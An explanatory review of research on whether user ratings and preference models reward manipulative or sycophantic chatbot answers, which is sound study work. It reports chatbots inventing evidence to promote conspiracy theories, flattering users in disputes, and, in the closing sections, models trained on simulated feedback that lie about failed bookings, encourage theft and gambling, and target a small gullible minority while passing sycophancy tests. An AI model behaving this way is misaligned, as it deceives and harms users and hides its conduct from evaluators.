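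Among the interviewees, 91% recognized product recommendations, while only 22% of the book buyers noticed bias in the bookselling chatbot. The interviewees saw a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, and someone was asking them about manipulation, whereas the book buyers had neither advantage. Paid raters who compare two answers have at least the first advantage, and an honest answer can expose what a manipulative one leaves out. The comparison helps less if both answers flatter the user, or if the rater is thinking only about which one is more useful. Users who press thumbs up in a chat window typically see a single answer, so training on their feedback lacks even this protection.

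In 57 of the 310 cases where participants recognized manipulation, or 18%, they still preferred the manipulative reply. Only one person did so for the product recommendations, but about a third did for flattery. One participant described the flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". A high rating from this person would accurately report what they liked, and pointing out the flattery would not change the rating.

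### Do warnings help?

Experiments that told people about the technique being used on them had little success in protecting them, though this should have worked if people were influenced only because they failed to spot the technique. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, about half the people shown a "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. Around 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising.

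Salvi and colleagues used a more forceful approach, with an advance warning and book labels. The average score on a combined measure of whether people noticed bias and named the right books rose from 18% to 35%. Sponsored choices fell slightly, but the margins of error allow anything from a slight increase to a drop of about 12 points. The warning may have helped somewhat, but it clearly left most of the chatbot's influence intact.

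Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the writing assistant's bias beforehand and told others immediately afterward. Neither reduced the shift in opinion. This surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, and she wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the biased suggestion. The book labels appeared while people were choosing, so changing the timing alone probably isn't enough. But those labels didn't identify which of the chatbot's sentences to distrust. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but didn't apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Interfaces that point out particular tactics might work better, and a later section considers them.

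### Is unnoticed influence always wrong?

People absorb opinions from friends, teachers and newspapers all the time and usually can't say where a view came from, so influence isn't wrong just because it goes unnoticed. In the stockings study, shoppers were influenced even though nobody was trying to manipulate them. Jakesch and colleagues relate their results to a long line of research on ordinary social influence, and they judged that the opinion shift in their experiment was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of everyday advertising.

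This is a fair objection to treating every unnoticed effect as manipulation. It is weaker when someone chooses the direction of the influence and hides it, as the researchers did with the sponsored books and the writing assistants. People can discount advice from a friend whose politics they know, but most participants thought the biased assistant was balanced. Scale also matters, because friends influence people in different directions, whereas one model may influence millions of users in the same direction. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing experiments, told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election.

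One way to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence is to tell people what happened and see whether they stand by their choice. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, once before revealing the purpose of the experiment and once after. At first, roughly a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point among those who had used the search page. Some people minded the influence, but most of those who had first kept their book still wanted it.

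Their loyalty is weaker evidence of approval than it seems. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* notes that people tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, so some of this support may have come from the act of choosing. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random from lists of well-liked titles, so a redirected reader probably lost little. Someone who learned that a chatbot had steered them to a fitness tracker that never arrived would have more reason to object.

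## Do people give manipulative answers higher ratings?

People often rate a chatbot that misleads or flatters them at least as highly as one that doesn't. In the fitness-tracker experiment, the manipulative and neutral chatbots got almost the same ratings. In other experiments, chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory or took the user's side in a quarrel got higher ratings than chatbots that argued against the theory or the user. Ratings from real conversations follow a similar pattern, although they seem to be lower in some cases where people acted on the AI's help and regretted it.

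### What "disempowerment potential" means

The largest body of evidence on real ratings comes from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which Sharma and colleagues searched for a broader problem than manipulation. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

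The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, which distorts a belief. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really see it that way, which distorts a value judgment. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which distorts an action.

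A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could plausibly lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and shapes how the patient understands an illness, but whose actions determine whether the patient is harmed. They used "actualized" only for conversations with signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing "I should have listened to my own intuition."

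Disempowerment potential differs from manipulation. Someone who asks Claude to write a breakup message and sends it unchanged may show potential for distorted action, even if nothing bypassed their reasoning. Anthropic stresses that users "are not being passively manipulated", since they typically ask for these answers and accept them with little resistance. The measure can also miss manipulation, such as a single misleading remark about a $130 tracker, which would probably score low because the scale gives more weight to repeated patterns and high stakes. The two still overlap, since Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically confirming what they already thought.

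### How common were these conversations?

Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests for coding help, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, failing to correct a minor factual error counted as mild, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. To protect privacy, the researchers read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves.

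Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Distorted value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Small percentages can still involve many people. If the rate were the same, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

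Signs of actual distortion were rarer, appearing in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. The researchers found none for value judgments. They regard these figures as lower bounds because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

All of these rates are rough. Opus's ratings matched human ones exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time, but Sharma and colleagues compared them on only 50 conversations, too few to show how often Opus wrongly flags a harmless one. If Opus mistakenly rated just 1% of the 110,233 conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false alarms, nearly as many as the roughly 1,140 conversations it rated severe for distorted beliefs. In a test, the first screening step made the opposite error, discarding about 12% of the conversations that the full process would have rated moderate or severe.

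Outsiders can't easily check the results. In a separate post, Anthropic acknowledges that independent researchers have had to choose between analyses published by the labs, which often address the labs' own questions, and public datasets that may not reflect typical use. The company has begun letting a few outside institutions run their own studies on Claude data.

### Which conversations did users rate highly?

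To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had chosen to rate thumbs up or thumbs down. These users may not be typical, and they probably rate most often when an answer is unusually good or bad.

Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs up more often than the sample average, whether the potential distortion was of the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs also received thumbs up more often than average. But thumbs up were much less common than average when there were signs that a user's value judgments or actions had become distorted.

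One plausible explanation is that people like this kind of help until something goes wrong. Users who send a message that Claude wrote soon see how their partner reacts, but users who come to believe that their colleagues are spying on them may never find out that this is false. Most users who adopted such beliefs expressed no regret.

The researchers' category definitions may explain part of the pattern, however. Opus's instructions for a severe rating on beliefs included the user rarely pushing back, and people who don't argue with an answer are more likely to be pleased with it. The evidence that someone had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a compliment. The evidence of a distorted action was often regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs down. The low ratings for distorted value judgments deserve the least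 weight, because Sharma and colleagues couldn't find any clear examples to check that classifier against.

The comparison is also correlational, since users were not randomly assigned to more or less disempowering conversations. People who want a firm answer may be more likely both to get one and to rate it generously. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. Topic differences are a less likely explanation because the pattern was consistent across topics.

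Users didn't give lower ratings to conversations with disempowerment potential, which suggests that they either didn't notice it or didn't dislike it. Training on such feedback would therefore do little to discourage the behavior. A preference model that the researchers tested didn't reliably discourage it either.

Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated sample over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, people began to use it differently, or different people started leaving ratings.

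### Chatbots that promote conspiracy theories

Randomized experiments provide the comparison that thumbs ratings lack. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI that had been told to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

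The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked the theory. Participants gave the promoting chatbot better ratings on several measures:

| Measure | Promoting | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
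| Collaborative, not adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

People considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. Trust in AI increased in both groups, and slightly more among those who had talked to the promoting chatbot. The ratings followed the same pattern with the standard version of GPT-4o. (One sentence in the paper, about all four experiments combined, gives the advantage to debunking. It contradicts the abstract and the discussion, so it is probably a slip.)

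People may have rated the promoting chatbot higher for reasons other than its deception. They had picked theories they half believed, so the debunking chatbot had to challenge them while the promoting one could agree. Arguments for a conspiracy theory may also be more novel than arguments against it. No group talked to a neutral chatbot, so the difference in ratings could mean that people disliked debunking more than they liked promotion. Whatever the cause, a preference model trained on these ratings would score the misleading chatbot higher.

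Afterward, the researchers told participants that the promoting chatbot might have used false information and had a second AI rebut its claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. So people can recover from this kind of influence if someone corrects it promptly. The second AI had an unusual advantage, though, because it could read the whole conversation and the first chatbot's secret instructions. Participants had rated the promoting chatbot before the correction, so the experiment didn't test whether the correction would have lowered their ratings.

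In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, the share of clearly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking remained about as effective as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

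The remaining effect came partly from true statements that the chatbot selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. A rater who checked each sentence separately would find little wrong with such an answer.

The fourth experiment tested newer models with their normal safeguards in place. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points, so developers can evidently train a model to resist such instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

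### Advice that takes the user's side

The conspiracy chatbots were following instructions to persuade, but models can also be sycophantic without being told to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster did behave badly. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

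Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read an AI reply that either supported or criticized them. The supportive replies were GPT-4o's own, from a version older than the 2025 update that was widely criticized for sycophancy. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

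In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were afterward more convinced that they were in the right than people who talked to the critical chatbot, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologize or do something else to repair the relationship. They rated the responses' quality 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Participants described the two chatbots as objective or fair about equally often.

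The comparison probably exaggerates how much people prefer sycophancy to good advice, because Cheng and colleagues told the critical chatbot to treat the user's behavior as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Few people would enjoy that conversation, and a chatbot that gave fair advice might have been rated as highly as the sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot was more realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

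In the live chats, the researchers also could not tell who was at fault. Some participants may have been reasonably reluctant to apologize because they had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already judged the poster to be in the wrong. In those disputes, the supportive reply raised people's sense of being right by about two points and lowered their willingness to make amends by about one and a half. But it may be easier to change someone's mind about an imaginary dispute than about a real one.

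### Do people benefit from the AI they like?

Participants in these experiments rated the AI within minutes of talking to it. Two longer trials, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, also checked how people were doing weeks later.

In the first study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Even when the advice had high stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

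Following the advice did not make them noticeably better off than the control group. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice felt better than those who hadn't, but this was equally true when the advice was about hobbies. Those who followed advice may simply have been more motivated to change something in their lives.

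These results provide little evidence about whether the advice was good. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports of what they had done and measured well-being, not the quality of decisions. They also filtered out potentially harmful replies, although fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one. The quality of AI advice also affects whether people follow it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

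The second trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tracked how people's feelings about an AI changed over time. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it friendlier or more distant to varying degrees. The friendliest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves. Another 1,506 people had just one conversation.

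At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people liked the friendly versions slightly less and the distant ones more. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically collect overstate how much people will like such behavior in the long run. Collecting ratings later would have reduced this bias but not removed it, since the friendlier versions were still ahead after a month.

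The wording of the question mattered more than the timing. When Kirk and colleagues asked how *helpful* the AI was, people gave friendly and distant versions almost identical scores throughout the month. A developer who trained a model on answers to that question would have had no reason to make it friendlier.

People who talked to the friendlier versions felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in having an AI companion, by about 6 points on each measure. About 23% of all participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that friendliness caused this combination in roughly one in every 23 people exposed to it. A month with a friendlier version had no discernible effect on people's emotional or social health.

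### Are users mistaken, or do they want something else?

Users who praise an answer that researchers consider harmful may be making a mistake they would correct if they knew more. Or they may want something the researchers value less, such as reassurance, company or not having to decide.

The conspiracy experiments are the clearest case of a mistake. An automated fact-check classified 91% of participants' theories as false, and once people heard the correction, they believed the theories less than they had at the start. Nothing suggests they wanted the AI to deceive them. They were also cautious about repeating what they had heard. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Talking to a debunking chatbot cut the share who would post in favor of the theory by 24 percentage points. With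 the three models that mostly complied, talking to a promoting chatbot raised that share by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post publicly than about pressing thumbs up in a private chat.

It is harder to call users mistaken when they want someone else to take over a task or decision. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't consider deference harmful in itself. A person who dreads writing to their landlord may be glad to send whatever Claude drafts. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial enjoyed the friendlier AI and were no worse off on the health measures, so their preference for it wasn't obviously an error. Someone who asks GPT-4o about a career change may mainly want help making up their mind, which a well-being questionnaire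 wouldn't measure.

People might rate sycophantic advice highly because it gives them what they want or because it misleads them. After a quarrel, some people want comfort, and a chatbot that takes their side provides it. Others want to know whether they behaved badly, and they might mistake the same reply for an impartial opinion. The participants who called the sycophantic chatbot objective seem to have made this mistake.

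Asking people again later could help separate the two groups. The users who regretted sending Claude's messages had changed their minds after seeing the results. But this helps only if people find out that something went wrong. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude showed no sign of doubt, so a developer who asked again a month later would probably get another thumbs up.

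## Do preference models favor manipulative answers?

People often rate misleading or flattering answers highly, but during training a preference model, rather than a person, scores most answers. The few direct tests suggest that preference models neither reliably penalize manipulative answers nor strongly favor them. Many preference models do overrate unwarranted agreement and confidence, which manipulative answers often use.

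### Where a preference model's errors come from

A preference model inherits its raters' errors and can also make errors that they didn't. Suppose that users are right in 80% of the prompts in a dataset, and that raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 90% of the time when the user is right but only 40% of the time when the user is wrong. A preference model that can't distinguish these cases learns only that agreeing answers win 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). It will give agreement a bonus of about 1.4 points on every prompt, including those where most raters chose the correction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that preference data could teach this kind of overly broad lesson.

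A preference model might penalize manipulation, ignore it or reward it, and best-of-N sampling can help show which. As N grows, manipulative answers should become rarer if the model penalizes them and more common if it rewards them. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change:

change in rate = N × Cov(M, U^(N−1))

Here M is 1 for a manipulative answer and 0 otherwise, and U is the share of possible answers that score no higher than this one. The covariance, Cov, is positive when the two quantities tend to rise together. If the scores are unrelated to manipulation, the covariance is zero and the rate is the same for any N. When N is 32, U^31 is about 0.73 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.04 for one at the 90th, so the result depends almost entirely on the top few answers.

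If the rate doesn't change, manipulation may have no effect on the preference model's scores, or it may raise them on some prompts and lower them on others. Shapira and colleagues found this mixed effect for agreement with false beliefs, so an average over many prompts can hide a problem.

### Answers that take over the user's judgment

Sharma and colleagues ran a best-of-N test of this kind for disempowerment potential, the broader problem they had studied in real conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a bad answer, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a personal decision. A smaller model, told to be as validating and decisive as possible, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often drew disempowering answers. They sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those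 instructions, and had Opus label the disempowering ones.

A standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, picked the best of the 32. For comparison, the researchers calculated how often the chosen answer would be disempowering if a preference model always avoided answers with that label, or always selected them. These are the lowest and highest rates that any choice among the answers could produce.

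The standard preference model did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. It was less favorable to them than the thumbs-up ratings from Claude's users would suggest, but it did little to screen them out.

The paper includes pairs of answers in which the disempowering one scored higher. In one pair, a user with a report due hasn't eaten by the afternoon and asks the AI to "just decide for me". An answer that told them to stop and eat, then work for 45 minutes, scored 0.838. The other gave much the same advice but added that the user knew their own situation better, and it scored −0.139. In another pair, a parent asks what to do about a toddler's tantrum over the television. Both answers advised keeping the television off, but the more commanding one scored 1.246 and the other 0.559.

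None of these answers bypasses anyone's reasoning, and many people would find the blunt advice to eat something more helpful. Sharma and colleagues chose the pairs as illustrations, so the pairs may not be typical, but they show that the label covers bossy but sensible advice as well as answers that confirm delusions. A preference model could be right to favor the sensible advice but wrong to favor confirming delusions, and a single overall rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

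Opus also sometimes classified two answers differently for no apparent reason, and Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured. But random errors could also hide a real effect. If Opus mislabeled a random 20% of answers, a true fall from 50% to 30% would be measured as a fall from 50% to 38%. The researchers selected prompts that were likely to produce disempowering answers, so the test doesn't show how often a preference model would favor such answers in ordinary use. It also doesn't show how another company's preference model would behave.

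### Answers that agree with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they produced a convincing sycophantic answer that endorsed it. The preference model scored this answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer won 45% of the time.

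The 95% figure probably has as much to do with curt replies as with sycophancy. The researchers also used another preference model's scores to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, so it was much harder to beat than a typical answer. Like the preference model, crowd workers without internet access tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

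Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 preference model made some kinds of sycophancy rarer, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. It reduced sycophancy more when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the preference model scored. The preference model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from sycophantic ones better than its ordinary scores reflected.

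Claude 2 is obsolete, but newer preference models have a similar weakness. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five public preference models, four of them at or near the top of a standard leaderboard. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the right answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the model favored that answer.

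| Preference model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |

An ideal preference model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model favored most wrong suggestions, even though it had ranked the right answer first when the user suggested nothing. Skywork-Llama-8B did so about half as often. Both are built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference must come largely from how developers turned that model into a preference model, which means developers have some control over the problem. Fein and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, so their results may not carry over to advice about a quarrel or a purchase.

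It isn't clear how much of this comes from raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to judge how strongly each answer in three public datasets of human comparisons validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was the more validating one in 35.5% of pairs and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers were equally validating.

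In HH-RLHF, the preference for validation was larger when users made valid factual claims (14.5 points) than when they made invalid claims about morality or relationships (3.4 points). Raters who favor agreement mainly when the user is right aren't rewarding flattery. But in Chatbot Arena, the preference for validating those invalid moral and relationship claims was 23.4 points, while Community Alignment had a slight preference against validating them. A preference model could therefore learn quite different preferences depending on which dataset it is trained on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any preference models on these datasets, so their results don't show how much of each pattern a model would learn.

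### Confidence, length and style

A manipulative answer can also score higher by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. Fein and colleagues compared pairs of identical answers, except that one began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the answer was wrong, all five preference models favored the version without the hedge, although the hedged one was more honest. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, because they often scored wrong answers without the hedge above correct answers with it.

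The penalty might help explain why the disempowering answers scored higher in Sharma and colleagues' examples, since the alternatives contained phrases like "you know your kid and your situation best." The answers also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess. But the penalty does give a sales chatbot an incentive to leave out a caveat such as "I can't tell whether this tracker works, because nobody has reviewed it."

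Attempts to fix one bias can create another. The DeBERTa model favored long answers. Developers of newer preference models tried to remove this well-known bias from their training data, but Fein and colleagues found that several of these models penalize length instead, and sometimes score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one. All five models were also sensitive to the order in which a question listed its options, and to how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Writing style explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on average, but 4–16% for some language models.

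Such quirks have little to do with influence, but they can make a manipulative answer win or lose for reasons no rater had in mind. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, hedging and order by removing a simple pattern from the preference model's internal activity. This didn't work for sycophancy, because making a preference model less likely to favor agreement with users who were wrong also made it less likely to favor agreement with users who were right, or caused other problems.

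### Do AI judges avoid these errors?

An AI judge may not apply its written principles faithfully. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a preference model that scores answers on named behaviors and computes a weighted sum of the scores, which makes its preferences easy to read. The researchers fitted the weights to choices that Gemma, a Google model, made when guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it.

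Sometimes the principles given to a judge favor sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. For supportiveness, it wrote that good answers "validate" users' views, and for social harmony, that they "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, each using a judge that followed instructions favoring one of 20 values or its opposite.

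After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the values agreed with users inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposite values. The largest gap, for supportiveness, was 6 percentage points. The effects were modest, and the researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to produce them. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

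### What if the scores reward persuasion?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a preference model that predicts which answers change people's minds rather than which ones people like. UK adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. In new conversations, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

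This made open Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive. The smaller of the two, with 8 billion parameters, went from shifting opinion by about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, gained only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

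With the Llama models, the selected replies contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and the share of claims that an automated fact-checker judged accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points. Throughout the project, chatbots were more persuasive when they made more claims. Across the styles of argument that the researchers requested, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so selection probably also favored replies with other persuasive features.

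Inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The preference model may have favored replies with many claims, whether or not they were true, and so let in more errors. A developer using such a preference model could therefore make a chatbot less accurate without wanting it to mislead anyone.

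The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is evidence about selecting for persuasion, which need not involve manipulation. It doesn't show that ordinary preference models select for either. They trained their preference model on changes in opinion instead of ratings, and it chose only among replies from a chatbot instructed to persuade. An ordinary preference model would make similar choices only if raters happened to like the replies that changed their minds.

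## Does training on human feedback make models manipulative?

Training on feedback has produced clearly manipulative models in experiments where another AI played the users. The evidence from real people is weaker. One widely cited experiment found that training made a model's wrong answers more convincing, but its setup had serious faults. Companies that trained AI products on their customers' reactions found that the products flattered people and used some odd tricks to avoid bad scores. Their published accounts describe nothing like the targeted manipulation in the simulations.

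### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a model would learn if a company trained it directly on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all of their conversations.

In each round, the model answered users whose opening messages Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. Another AI, usually a second copy of the same Llama model, took the user's point of view and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on both groups and used the updated version in the next round, repeating the process until the ratings stopped rising.

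| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a habit such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip, table or event | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
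| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

One simulated therapy user was a pharmacist with a gambling habit who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when the model admitted the problem, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through, to keep asking for details as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This is much like the hidden installation errors in Lang and colleagues' example, except that here a model found the strategy through training.

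The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because their method could reinforce only what the model produced by chance, and its safety training discouraged such behavior. They suggest that small differences between the early, acceptable answers were enough to start the process. An answer that is slightly too encouraging pleases this kind of user slightly more, so each round can build on the last. These users already liked the early attempts, so Christiano's hope that raters would catch early, clumsy tampering doesn't apply here.

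Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, learned similar behavior. All of these are small models from 2024, and the researchers expect better training methods to make the manipulation more effective. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but these were too unstable to show more harm than conversations of one or two turns, so we can learn little from the experiment about manipulation that builds up over time.

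The most important limitation is that no real person rated anything. The researchers' instructions determined what the simulated users liked. For example, a user who took up gambling on the model's advice enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of this are unrealistic, and say they aimed to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. Their results show that a model will learn through training to find and exploit users who reward harmful answers, but not how many such users exist. Repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

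### Targeting 2% of users

Many people who ask a chatbot about their drinking would rather hear a difficult truth than encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Most users now rewarded sound advice, and only a gameable minority rewarded encouragement. Background notes, like those in a chatbot's memory, described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent.

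Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving properly with almost everyone else. In one pair of nearly identical test conversations, changing the user's character traits changed the model's advice.

The gameable users, only 2% of the total, may have had so much influence partly because the researchers trained on only the top and bottom 6.25% of conversations by rating. If the researchers ranked all users' conversations together, and if the gameable users gave the most extreme ratings, those users could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. A company that weighted all conversations equally would give them far less influence. But real ratings may be skewed in a similar way, because people are more likely to rate an answer that is unusually good or bad.

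The 2% result also relied on an almost perfect cue. As an earlier section explained, targeting such a small group pays only if the model can pick its members out with some confidence, and here the notes practically labeled them. Follow-up experiments made the cue weaker or more arbitrary, but in populations where half the users were gameable:

- When the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, the model learned to manipulate people who liked red.
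- Without notes, and with opening messages that gave little away, it struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but managed after two.
- When both groups opened with identical messages, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

In the last case, about four in five harmful conversations were with gameable users (0.75 / 0.95). Williams and colleagues expect these rates to change with the size of the gameable group. Nobody tested whether a model with only faint cues would still target a group as small as 2% of users.

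### Why tests and filters missed it

The researchers gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In the sycophancy tests, a user suggests an answer to a quiz question, or asks for feedback on a poem or argument and says whether they like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. The model trained with 2% gameable users was indistinguishable from the original on these tests.

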